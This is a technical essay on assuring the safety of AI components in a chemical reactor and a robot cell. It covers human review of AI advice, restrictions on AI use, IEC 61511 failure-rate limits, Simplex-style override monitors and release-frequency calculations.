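Two online experiments found that explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated six job applicants with the help of an AI that scored three of them 40 per cent too low. Participants who saw explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who did not. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with advice from an AI. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which by itself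 was associated with fewer people abandoning a correct judgement for wrong advice. But explanations also increased trust in the AI's competence and led people to assign it more of the responsibility, and both were associated with more acceptance of wrong advice.

Neither task resembles running a reactor, and participants faced no serious consequences for mistakes. The shift in responsibility could still matter in a plant, where an operator who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong may have to justify the decision to a manager.

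Correct advice can do harm if its explanation is wrong. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, incorrect explanations of correct advice led participants to learn faulty reasoning, and they did worse at the task once the AI was removed. Suppose the reactor's model correctly recommends more cooling, but the display attributes this to the time since the batch began instead of a failing agitator. The operator cools the vessel in time but learns to judge the next upset by batch time instead of checking the agitator.

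Explaining where the AI is weak looks more promising than explaining each output. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which some participants were told about a specific situation where the AI could make errors. They outperformed the others, particularly when the AI was wrong, and trusted it no less after using it. This approach also suits a busy control room because operators can learn the weakness in training, but it works only for weaknesses that the developers have found.

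Information about the model's uncertainty may also help operators. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), people diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults with an AI agent. They did worse when the agent's diagnosis was uncertain, and fuller explanations helped them most in those cases. In *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, Shin and Lee propose showing nuclear operators how far to trust each diagnosis, so that they can judge when the model is wrong. Uncertainty information cannot alert operators to errors that the model makes with full confidence.

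### How much human review is worth

Suppose the reactor's model gives wrong advice once in 1,000 decisions and operators catch 70 per cent of these errors. The share of decisions in which an operator follows wrong advice is:

0.001 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000

Without any review, it would be 10 in 10,000. The result depends heavily on the catch rate:

| Circumstances | Errors caught | Wrong advice followed, per 10,000 decisions |
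|---|---|---|
| The factory workers' rate with heatmaps | 96.9% | 0.3 |
| The original assumption | 70% | 3 |
| The radiologists' rate with heatmaps | 50.8% | 4.9 |
| Half the errors come during alarm floods, when operators catch only 20 per cent | 45% | 5.5 |
| Errors are so rare that operators check only 40 per cent of the advice | 28% | 7.2 |

The last two rows use invented figures, but both situations are plausible. If the model gives advice 20 times a day and five teams share the work, each team gets wrong advice about once in 250 days. Between errors, the team sees about 1,000 correct recommendations, which encourages it not to check. The factory's AI, by contrast, was wrong on about five of 200 pictures. Workers typically took about five seconds per picture, so they saw an error every three or four minutes. None of the experiments above measured how many errors people catch when errors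 are as rare as in the reactor.

Time pressure is a problem because it tends to coincide with the model's errors. An unusual upset takes the model outside its training data and also sets off the alarms that keep the operator busy. This is a common-cause failure of the model and the operator. Multiplying the model's error rate by the share of errors that operators miss on quiet days is therefore likely to underestimate how often errors go uncaught.

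The factory workers with heatmaps also overruled 1.4 per cent of the AI's correct calls. At that rate, the reactor's operators would overrule about 140 correct recommendations in every 10,000 decisions while catching at most 10 wrong ones. Such mistakes help to explain why people working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, for example when screening baggage, as In-Mind's review article *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports. Whether human review is still worthwhile depends on the consequences of a mistaken rejection, which may be a spoiled batch if the operator cools the vessel more than necessary or a runaway if the operator cools it too little.

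HSE's standard figure for operator error does not fill the gap. HSE usually assumes that an operator fails on one demand in ten, but this applies to operators in a well-designed system who have to take a known correct action. Here the operator has to notice that plausible advice is wrong, with no alarm to warn of the error, and the radiologists failed at a comparable task about half the time. This evidence does not support using HSE's figure to bring the reactor down to 1 in 10,000.

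Small tests do not justify much credit either. If 14 out of 20 operators catch a planted error, the observed rate is 70 per cent, but we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is above about 49 per cent. The safety case should then assume that about 5 in 10,000 decisions go wrong. If nobody has measured the catch rate, it should assume that all 10 do.

### Testing a display before relying on it

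A plant can measure the catch rate in a simulator by planting wrong advice. The following procedure draws on the experiments above:

1. Write down the decision, the time available and the catch rate that the safety case needs. To show a rate above 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, 29 operators must each catch an independent planted error, with no misses.
2. Collect real mistakes of the model, and run it with faulty sensors to produce more. Show each one with the explanation that the display would actually generate. Include some correct advice with a wrong explanation.
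3. Test the people who will use the display. Students are adequate for early versions. For *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, researchers used a replica of a power-grid control room and looked for participants with substantial expertise, although pandemic restrictions meant testing individuals instead of full teams.
4. Compare operators who have the explanation with others who have only the advice, and with a group that has no AI. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the explanation helped.
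5. Add the alarms, telephone calls and other duties of a real upset. Keep planted errors rare, ideally by hiding one in each operator's routine simulator training over several months, because people who expect errors look for them.
6. Score the state of the plant rather than the route the operator took. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that operators can reach a successful outcome in many ways, which makes controlled experiments difficult. Record the wrong advice followed, the correct advice rejected and the time taken, and ask questions during the run to measure awareness. Whether operators like the display is a poor guide to how well they perform with it.
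7. Count everyone. Senoner and colleagues left out six workers who ran out of time and two for obvious misbehaviour, which they defined as approving every product. This is sensible when comparing two displays, but a plant employs such people too, and someone who approves everything misses every defect that the AI misses.
8. Repeat the test when the model or the display changes, and after operators have used it for some months. Include runs with the AI switched off to check that they can still manage the reactor without it.

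## Restricting the AI when its failure probability cannot be assessed

Nobody can show that the robot cell's camera misses no more than one entry in ten million, and the reactor's operators may not notice when their model gives bad advice. The owners can still use these models if they restrict them so that an error does little harm.

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC), states that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. It concludes that a system's integrity may have to come from its architecture, or how the AI connects to the other parts. The claim that no method exists is too strong for modest limits on failure probability, which staged tests can show a component meets, but fair for limits so low that testing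 would take centuries.

### Six restrictions

The table runs from the strongest restriction to the weakest.

| Restriction | Hazard that remains | Evidence still needed | How it erodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use | Whatever the existing protection misses | The record of the existing protection | A supplier adds AI to a device the plant already uses |
| Offline use in design | A wrong result becomes part of the plant | An independent check of each result | Engineers check less after a run of good results |
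| Advice only | An operator follows wrong advice | The share of errors that operators catch | Operators accept advice by habit and lose their skills |
| Control within fixed output limits | A harmful sequence of permitted outputs | Proof that the plant tolerates every permitted sequence | Managers widen the limits to raise production |
| Narrowed operating domain | Errors inside the domain, and unnoticed departures from it | A failure rate for the domain and for the device that detects departures | The plant changes its products, staff or layout |
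| Frozen learning | Every error the model already makes | A failure rate for the frozen version | Retrained versions arrive as routine updates |

Narrowing the domain and freezing the model only make the AI's failure rate easier to measure. The AI still makes the decision, so its errors do as much harm as before. If the failure rate remains unknown, these two restrictions are not enough by themselves.

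Refusing AI is reasonable where a failure would be disastrous and no conventional system could step in. CNSC, ONR and NRC expect owners to find AI very hard to justify in such cases. But an owner can enforce a ban only by knowing which devices in the plant contain AI. Suppliers now build it into some industrial devices, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies. The guidance advises owners to make suppliers disclose AI features and to keep control themselves over switching those features off.

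When engineers use AI offline, they have time to check its output, but an error they overlook can still cause trouble. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of a model that analyses maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, causing more reactor shutdowns and extra demands on the reactor's protection system. CISA describes a similar model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, but lists only the risk that staff replace parts too early. The more dangerous error is to miss a failing part that staff would otherwise have inspected.

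If the AI only advises operators, the safety case can take credit only for the errors that tests show operators catch. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that people stop monitoring a system that usually works, and so no longer provide an effective backup. CISA recommends training operators to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or their own senses. A small software change can also remove the restriction. For example, the AI would be controlling the plant if the software applied each recommendation unless the operator objected within a minute.

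Fixed output limits suit the reactor. Suppose simple logic keeps the coolant valve between 50 and 100 per cent open, whatever the learned controller requests. Engineers must then show that the reactor stays safe at 50 per cent, even when a batch heats early, and consider whether the controller could wear out the valve by swinging between the limits every few seconds. If 50 per cent is too little for a hot vessel, the lower limit must rise with the temperature. Output limits do not work for the camera, because its only outputs are "stop" and "run", and "run" is unsafe whenever a person is within reach of a dangerous arm.

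Narrowing the operating domain sometimes makes the failure limit testable. The robot cell is allowed at most 10⁻⁶ missed entries per hour. If a locked gate kept everyone out except for two inspections in a 2,000-hour working year, the camera could miss one entry in 1,000 and still meet that limit, and its designers could test for that miss rate. With so few entries, however, the owner could instead switch off the arm before each inspection.

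The system must also detect when conditions leave the domain. A light sensor can stop the arm when the cell is too dark, but recognising unusual clothing probably takes another learned model. Suppose one entry in 1,000 falls outside the domain, a monitor detects 99 per cent of these, and the network misses the rest. The system then misses one entry in 100,000, which is 100 times the limit. Domains also tend to grow. CNSC, ONR and NRC describe the temptation to take a vision model that detects fire in an auxiliary building and reuse it in a room full of safety equipment, where conditions may differ from those in its training data.

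### The conservative default in process safety

Process plants already have a rule for control systems whose reliability nobody has demonstrated. It is in IEC 61511, whose 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment, was still the current one when IEC (2026) listed the series in February. Two clauses in Part 1 limit how far a risk assessment may trust a control system that does not itself meet the safety standard:

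- Under clause 8.2.2, a company may not assume that the control system causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour. HSE applies the same limit, which most companies round to one failure in ten years.
- Under clause 9.3.2, a company that counts the control system as a layer of protection may claim that it reduces the risk by a factor of ten at most. It must therefore assume that the layer fails on at least one demand in ten.

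The first edition set similar limits, the second of them in clause 9.4.2. IEC (2003) explained the hourly limit in its guidance to that edition. Any lower failure rate would fall in the range reserved for functions with a SIL, and companies should not place that much confidence in systems built without the standard's safeguards.

Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis and a contributor to the American committee on the standard since 1994, considers the hourly figure very pessimistic for ordinary equipment. At that rate, a small plant with 100 control loops would have about ten dangerous failures a year, more than he thinks plants experience. He still defends the figure, partly because staff can often change a control loop without a formal review.

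The tenfold credit is a maximum, and a protection layer must meet conditions that Marszal lists in a second talk for Kenexis to receive it. The layer must address the specific hazard and be independent of whatever started the accident. The company must also test and document the layer, secure it against tampering and review every change to it. Marszal's example is a furnace that heats liquid in tubes. If the flow of liquid drops, the control system turns the flame down to a minimum, which protects the tubes without a full shutdown. Marszal advises against giving the control loop any credit for protection if the loop's own failure caused the low flow.

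The IEC applied the same factor of ten to an operator who responds to an alarm, but only if the operator has training, a documented response and enough time. An operator who acts on an AI's warning should get no more credit.

### Whether a learned controller deserves these values

Clause 8.2.2 sets the lowest failure rate that a company may assume, though a particular controller may fail more often. Long experience suggests that this rate is cautious for conventional loops, but a newly trained controller has no such record. After one year without a dangerous failure, its owner can be 95 per cent confident only that its dangerous failure rate is below three a year, a limit about 34 times the rate in the clause.

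The difference affects how reliable the reactor's emergency trip must be. Suppose the company tolerates one runaway in 10,000 years, and every dangerous failure of the controller requires the trip to act. The table shows how often the trip may fail.

| Assumed dangerous failures of the controller | Permitted failures of the trip alone | With an independent alarm that earns the tenfold credit |
|---|---|---|
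| One in ten years | 1 demand in 1,000 | 1 demand in 100 |
| Three a year | 1 demand in 30,000 | 1 demand in 3,000 |

A trip that fails on one demand in 30,000 would be in the SIL 4 range. In the first edition of its standard, the IEC told companies to avoid SIL 4 functions where reasonably practicable, because such performance is difficult to achieve and maintain. Most plants will find it easier to restrict the controller than to build a trip good enough to compensate for it.

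The owner can assume the default failure rate for a learned controller if engineers can read it or prove that it obeys the important rules, and if they freeze it and review every new version. The IEC also counts sensor and valve failures toward this rate, so if that hardware fails dangerously once in 50 years, the model may add at most one dangerous failure in about 12 years. For a large network, or a controller that retunes itself after each batch, the owner should assume a rate based on evidence. Without evidence, the owner should assume that the worst possible output will occur and show that the plant can tolerate it.

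The tenfold credit is easier to justify than the hourly rate. Suppose a second learned model, with its own sensors, recognises a failing agitator and injects an inhibitor to stop the reaction. If it succeeds in all of 29 independent trials, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it works at least nine times in ten. They could run these trials on a simulator in a day, but the simulated faults must resemble real ones.

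Neither value can be used for the robot cell, because IEC 61511 covers process plants. The values would be useless in the cell anyway. At ten entries an hour, a device that fails on one demand in ten would fail to detect someone about once an hour.

### What regulators and agencies advise

Regulators give more definite advice about fallbacks than about failure rates or explanations.

| Source | Failure rate | Explanation | Fallback | Language models |
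|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNSC, ONR and NRC | No method exists for an AI component | Not currently feasible, though smaller modules may help | An independent system of sufficient reliability, unless the consequences of failure are tolerable | No separate advice |
| CISA | No figure, but owners should know how often to expect false alarms and misses | Interpretable models where possible | Conventional automation or manual control when the AI falls below set thresholds | Almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions |
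| HSE, on AI | None | None | Appropriate controls, not specified | None |

None of this creates new legal duties. The nuclear regulators say their paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and CISA describes its principles as voluntary. HSE relies on the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which is binding but sets goals without prescribing how to meet them. Employers must assess the risks of AI that affects safety at work and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. British plants still have to turn to HSE's older guidance on control systems for numbers. In that guidance, HSE also tells designers to prefer simple technology over complex.

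*The use of AI and machine learning in process plant operation* (Institution of Chemical Engineers, 2024) reports that a roundtable of engineers found Britain had no regulatory framework for the safe use of AI in process control. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) holds that existing law applies whatever the technology. Both can be true, because the law covers an AI controller on a reactor but does not specify what evidence of safety would be enough. HSE plans to publish new guidance on AI in 2026/27. It is also funding or supporting research on AI in process safety and on how people in hazardous industries perform when they rely on machines for some of their thinking.

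Only CISA gives specific advice on language models, the systems behind chatbots. It says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, mainly because they can generate plausible but false information. Developers also usually build some randomness into the models' answers, so the same sensor readings may produce different responses. According to CISA, companies typically run these models on business networks, using data exported from the plant. It recommends sending data outward without giving the AI a permanent connection back to the controls. A more capable model would make fewer such errors, but the owner would still have to show that its error rate meets the limit for the decision.

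CISA also does not settle whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial control. Owners who follow its advice to use these tools should therefore keep the fallback even if the explanations look convincing.

### When refusing AI also costs lives

Besides uncertainty about its failure rate, one reason for caution is that a network installed in a thousand cells may overlook the same kind of worker in all of them, whereas a conventional scanner that fails in one cell leaves the scanners in the others working. Another is that the people who estimate the network's failure rate often work for a company that wants to sell it.

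But existing protection also misses hazards, and refusing a model that would detect them leaves people at risk. CNSC, ONR and NRC accept this argument in some cases. They describe an AI that handles hazardous material inside a glove box, a sealed chamber that workers normally reach into through built-in gloves. The AI might damage the chamber, but this risk may be negligible compared with the benefit of lowering the workers' radiation dose. The regulators want evidence that the benefit outweighs the risk, and they advise designers to plan for recovery from a failure.

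The amount of testing an AI needs depends largely on whether it adds to the existing protection or replaces it. A scanner at the boundary of a robot cell cannot detect a worker who is already inside when someone restarts the arm. Suppose this happens once a year, and engineers add a camera that can only stop the arm and that detects the worker 95 per cent of the time. They could demonstrate that detection rate with 59 staged restarts and no misses, and dangerous restarts would fall to one every 20 years. Even if the camera made people less careful, they would have to be inside during a restart 20 times as often to cancel the benefit. If the camera replaced the scanner, engineers would have to test it over 30 million entries without a miss.

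Extra detection can do harm too. Suppose the reactor's agitator fails once in ten years and the trip misses one such failure in 200, which causes one runaway in 2,000 years. A learned model checks the agitator every minute and would prevent nine tenths of these runaways. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the model also causes about five false shutdowns a year. That is more than 50 false alarms for each real agitator failure, a ratio that CISA advises owners to work out. Shutdowns and restarts carry their own risks, so the model does more good than harm only if fewer than about one false shutdown in 12,000 leads to an equally serious accident.

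To decide between the two arguments, an owner should compare the expected yearly harm in the same installation with and without the AI. The comparison has to include accidents caused by false alarms and by people relying on the AI. It should also include the best conventional improvement the owner could buy instead, such as a second scanner inside the cell.

The owner can collect much of the evidence by running the AI silently beside the existing system. If the two systems were equally good, there would be about a 3 per cent chance that only the AI detected all of the first five hazards on which they disagreed. This comparison works only where the existing protection misses hazards often enough for people to count them. Where it almost never fails, nobody can show that the AI would do better, and the owner should keep the existing protection.

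### Choosing a restriction for the robot cell

An owner can apply these arguments in the following order:

1. State which decision the AI would make, what harm a wrong decision could cause and how often it may be wrong.
2. Check whether testing or proof can show that the AI meets this limit. If so, freeze that version and keep it within the domain that the evidence covers.
3. If not, look for a conventional device that can perform the safety function, and give it that job.
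4. Decide what the AI could add without being able to overrule the device, and compare the yearly harm with and without it.
5. Choose the weakest restriction under which every remaining error is either harmless or demonstrably rare enough. If no restriction achieves this, do not use the AI.
6. Record who may relax the restriction and what evidence they need.

The camera fails at step 2 because it is allowed to miss only one entry in ten million. A conventional laser scanner can do the job without having to recognise a person, and so can a light curtain, which stops the arm when anything interrupts a row of light beams. The owner should make one of these devices the safety function and check that the whole function, including the relay that cuts the power, meets SIL 2.

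This choice reduces production somewhat. If pallets cross the boundary ten times an hour and each stop lasts 30 seconds, the arm is idle for five minutes every hour. Letting the camera mute the scanner for pallets would put the network back at Level A1. Bringing the parts in on a conveyor, through an opening too small for a person, would be safer.

The camera can still protect a worker who is inside the cell when someone tries to restart the arm. The owner can let it stop the arm or block a restart, but not start the arm or mute the scanner. Because the scanner remains the safety function, the designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several detections in a row before the camera acts. Someone must still check that the cell is empty before pressing a reset button outside it. The risk assessment should not count any risk reduction from the camera, since ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers no accepted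 methods for a Class III network in this role. If false alarms tempt workers to bypass the camera, the owner should use it only to count parts.

Only the person responsible for the cell's risk assessment should be able to give the camera more authority, and only with evidence that it meets its failure limit.

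## Adding an independent system that can override the AI

The laser scanner in the robot cell is an override system, which is a separate system, assured by conventional means, that can overrule the AI and bring the equipment to a safe state. The reactor also needs an override system if its owner wants to keep the learned controller. The safety case then depends mainly on sensors, relays and valves, whose failure rates engineers know from long use.

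Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that companies should aim for the safe use of AI before they try to build safe AI. A safety-critical AI needs the same level of assurance as other safety-critical software. To provide it, developers would have to choose models they can analyse or force the AI to obey rules they can write down, and either choice gives up some of the performance that made the AI attractive. Companies usually want AI for reasons other than safety, such as a higher yield, so they can leave safety to conventional equipment.

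Winther and Fredriksen's main example is a car in which AI runs the cruise control, while simple rules and a radar prevent collisions and a cable in the road keeps the car in its lane. Few roads have such a cable, and they accept that AI is sometimes the only realistic option for autonomous driving. Their argument applies better to the reactor, because a thermometer can detect most of the danger.

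Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, similarly conclude that designers should trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with a hierarchy of less complex systems. They reason that engineers need a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which is infeasible for AI. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they add that attempts to make the model itself trustworthy typically provide little credible assurance. Their criticism is fair for a large network but too pessimistic for a controller small enough to verify.

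### Four designs

| Design | What it must detect | How early | Safe state it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trip | A plant measurement beyond a set limit | While the emergency equipment still has time to work | One that the trip can reach and hold without the AI |
| Monitor with a simpler controller | A plant close to the point where the simpler controller could no longer recover it | Before the simpler controller runs out of cooling power | A condition that the simpler controller can maintain |
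| Limiter on outputs | A command that would take the plant out of its safe range | Before the command reaches the valve | At least one permitted command in every safe condition |
| Monitor of the AI's inputs or confidence | Readings unlike the training data, or a doubtful output | Before the output takes effect | One that another device provides |

Designers decide when a separate trip should act by working backwards from the point where it would be too late. Suppose emergency cooling can no longer stop the reaction once the vessel is 30 degrees above target, and the vessel warms by at most 3 degrees a minute. The thermometer lags by one minute, the emergency valve takes half a minute to open, and the cold water needs three minutes to halt the rise. The vessel could warm by 13.5 degrees in those four and a half minutes, so the trip must act at no more than 16.5 degrees above target. If the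 learned controller could cause a rise of 6 degrees a minute, the trip would have to act at no more than 3 degrees above target, and ordinary temperature variations would keep shutting the reactor down.

A monitor that can switch to a simpler controller avoids some of these shutdowns. Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a Simplex system as having a verified monitor, a verified backup controller and a switch between the backup and the unverified controller. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

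*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a basic switching rule. The monitor predicts the plant's state one time step after the AI's command. If that state is safe, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

Checking only one step ahead may not be enough for a reactor, which can still be within its temperature limit when it is too late to stop it from exceeding that limit. *SAFTER* (2026) therefore requires that the backup can keep the plant safe until it reaches a state where it can remain safe. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sets a time limit for reaching such a state.

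The backup also needs spare capacity when it takes over. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the monitor switches before the backup's command would reach its maximum. Suppose the reactor's backup opens the coolant valve to 50 per cent at the target temperature and by another 5 percentage points for each degree above it. The valve would be fully open at 10 degrees above the target, so the monitor should switch earlier, perhaps at 8 degrees above.

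A poor backup makes the monitor intervene more often. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three designs of this kind and finds that they all evaluate the AI's command by what the backup could do next. If the reactor's backup responds slowly, the monitor has to take over early, even in upsets that the AI would have handled.

### Limiting the AI's commands

A limiter leaves the AI in control but changes any command that breaks a rule. Fixed limits on the coolant valve are the simplest kind. A barrier function tightens the limit as the plant approaches danger. For the reactor, let h be the number of degrees left before the temperature limit. The rule is:

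rate of change of h + αh ≥ 0

In other words, the vessel may warm by no more than αh degrees a minute. Suppose α is 0.1 per minute, the reaction would warm the vessel by 3 degrees a minute without cooling, and full coolant flow removes 5 degrees a minute. The limiter then enforces these values:

| Degrees below the limit | Fastest permitted rise, degrees a minute | Lowest permitted coolant flow |
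|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 20% |
| 10 | 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 60% |

If the AI commands a coolant flow of 30 per cent when the vessel is 5 degrees below the limit, the limiter raises the flow to 50 per cent. But if the reaction at the limit gives off enough heat to warm the vessel by more than 5 degrees a minute, even full flow breaks the rule, and the limiter has no permitted command. Engineers have to set the temperature limit low enough that this cannot happen, even with a dirty cooling jacket.

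The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that simple output limits can restrict an AI so much that it merely copies the limiter, which removes the reason for installing the AI. It notes that the sets of safe states that barrier functions use are typically conservative and do not actively bring a system back towards safety. It therefore recommends using the barrier to trigger a switch to a conventional controller, where one is available.

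*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares the main options. Barrier-function filters can make commands jump rapidly back and forth (chatter), and they usually solve an optimisation problem at every step. Designs that blend the AI's commands with the backup's are hard to verify because control passes between them continuously. Methods that calculate every state the plant could reach also need a lot of computing. The paper presents Simplex as the better option for systems with little time or computing power, though it also proposes its own Simplex design. Computing power matters little for a reactor that changes over minutes, but Simplex's single switch between the AI and the backup is easier for an assessor to check.

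### Monitoring the AI's inputs and confidence

A monitor can also check whether the AI's inputs resemble its training data. It can apply upper and lower limits to each reading, but TR 5469 describes simple limits as unlikely to find gaps in the training data, particularly when there are many inputs. For example, low agitator torque and high temperature may each be common in the training data but never occur together. The AI's own confidence is a poor substitute for this check because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

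*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) calls these confident errors silent failures. The paper's monitoring framework, FAME, checks the AI's inputs and outputs against safety rules. Engineers write each rule in a formal language for signals that change over time, and a program turns it into a small monitor. When the AI breaks a rule, the monitor triggers a separate response, such as an emergency stop.

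FAME was tested on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The rule required the network to detect any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. The monitor needed less than 0.1 per cent of the network's computing time.

| Simulated runs | Network failures | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary | The network was 99% reliable | No separate figure | 0 |
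| 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians | 31 | 29 (93.5%) | Not reported |

With only 31 failures, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the monitor detects more than about 81 per cent of failures. It might miss nearly one in five, which is too many for SIL 1. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate in ordinary runs could be as high as 3.6 per cent. At that rate, a reactor running 300 batches a year would have about 11 needless interventions. The false-alarm rate in bad weather matters more, because that is when a monitor is most likely to mistake a difficult scene for a failure.

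The detection rate also overstates the monitor's performance because Yang and Wang measured the network's reliability against the same rule that the monitor checks. In both cases the monitor missed, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the rule did not cover. They propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. A monitor can check this in a simulator, which records what each object really is, but in real use it would need another way to recognise the pedestrian. The robot cell has the same problem because, if the network never detects a kneeling worker, its output is the same as for an empty cell, and a rule about unsteady detections does not help.

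*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that runtime assurance requires a backup and a condition for switching to it, and that an alarm is not enough. Even a perfect input or confidence monitor therefore needs a trip or backup controller behind it. Such monitors are useful as an early warning.

### Calculating the reactor's release frequency

Suppose the company tolerates a release from the reactor once in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ a year. If the learned controller lets the vessel overheat, the trip should start emergency cooling. If the trip fails, a mechanical relief valve should open and send the contents to a catch tank. The relief valve fails on one in 100 demands. The trip's rate of undetected dangerous failures is 10⁻⁶ per hour, and technicians test the trip once a year.

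HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the formula for the trip's average probability of failure on demand. A hidden fault exists for half the test interval on average, so:

PFD = failure rate × test interval / 2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

The release frequency is the number of demands a year multiplied by the two failure probabilities. With one demand in ten years, it is:

0.1 × 0.0044 × 0.01 = 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year

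This is less than half the tolerable frequency. With one demand a year, the result is 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, more than four times the limit. The trip and relief valve are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the controller. The reactor meets the limit if the controller causes no more than about one demand in 4.4 years.

The calculation assumes that the trip's failure rate is constant, the yearly test finds every fault, and repairs take almost no time. It also assumes that the relief valve is large enough for the worst runaway, and that the controller, the trip and the relief valve fail independently. HSE's formula applies only when there is no more than one demand a year and no more than two demands for every test.

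Beyond that range, multiplying demands by PFD overstates the risk. A hidden fault matters only if a demand arrives before the next test, and the first such demand reveals it. If demands arrive at random at a rate d, the trip's failure rate is λ and the test interval is τ, the frequency of demands that first reveal a failed trip is:

λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−dτ)) / (dτ)]

Multiplying this by the relief valve's 0.01 gives the last column below, assuming that technicians repair the trip before the reactor restarts.

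| Demands a year | Releases a year, simple formula | Releases a year, if the first demand reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Almost continuous | No useful result | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last row is the most useful when nobody knows how the AI will behave. However often the AI endangers the reactor, the relief valve has to act only after the trip has failed, which happens 0.0088 times a year. The release frequency therefore cannot exceed 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, provided the failures are independent. To lower this limit to 10⁻⁵ a year, the trip's own failure rate must fall to 10⁻³ a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is at the strict end of SIL 2. An AI that endangered the reactor very often would keep causing shutdowns and its owner would soon remove it, but the safety case would not depend on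 its removal.

A trip with only one of each part is unlikely to achieve the assumed failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Lundteigen and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement on a gas flare, where a trip with one pressure sensor, one logic unit and one valve is backed up by a mechanical device. Their failure rates for the trip's parts, which they call hypothetical but close to handbook values, add up to 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. With that trip, the reactor would have 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ releases a year even at one demand in ten years, which exceeds its limit.

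Testing more often helps if demands are rare. At one demand a year, a test every two months would reduce the reactor's figure to 7.3 × 10⁻⁶. In the flare example, the number of tests needed rises from about 4 to 36 a year as demands increase from 2 to 20. Lundteigen and colleagues consider very frequent testing unrealistic because it wears out the equipment, and suggest counting successful responses to real demands as tests. More tests would not lower the upper limit when demands are almost continuous, because a trip failure would lead to an accident before a technician could find the failure.

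A second trip channel helps more. IEC 61511 already requires a SIL 2 function with more than one demand a year to keep working after one hardware fault. However, the risk is harder to calculate with two channels. In *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) simulated a two-channel system and found that the standard hourly formula can understate the risk when demands are neither rare nor frequent. A failed channel then stays hidden long enough for the other to fail too. They recommend simulating such systems instead of relying on the formula.

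### When one sensor serves both systems

Now suppose the controller and the trip share a thermometer that fails by reading too low once in a million hours. The controller reduces the coolant because the vessel seems cool, and the trip never registers a high temperature. Only the relief valve remains:

10⁻⁶ × 8,760 × 0.01 = 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year

This one component causes almost nine times the tolerable number of releases, even if the AI itself never makes a mistake. Yearly testing does not help because the fault causes a demand as soon as it occurs. The safety consultancy exida warns in *Why sharing components between SIS BPCS is not a good idea* that a failed shared device usually creates a demand and weakens the protection at the same time. Boeing's MCAS is a real example of a hazard from a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the two 737 MAX accidents to a failure to deal with the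 likelihood and hazards of a fault in one angle-of-attack sensor.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, recommend treating any single event that can disable a whole safety function as an extra component in series. Applied to the reactor, this gives:

release frequency = 0.01 × (d × PFD + c) + r

Here c is the yearly rate of events that cause a demand and disable the trip, and r is the rate of events that also disable the relief valve. At 0.1 demands a year, ordinary failures use 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ of the limit and leave 5.6 × 10⁻⁶. That allows an event that disables only the trip at most once in about 1,800 years if r is zero, or one that disables both at most once in about 180,000 years if c is zero. Independence therefore allows for shared causes, as long as they are rare enough to fit within the remaining 5.6 × 10⁻⁶.

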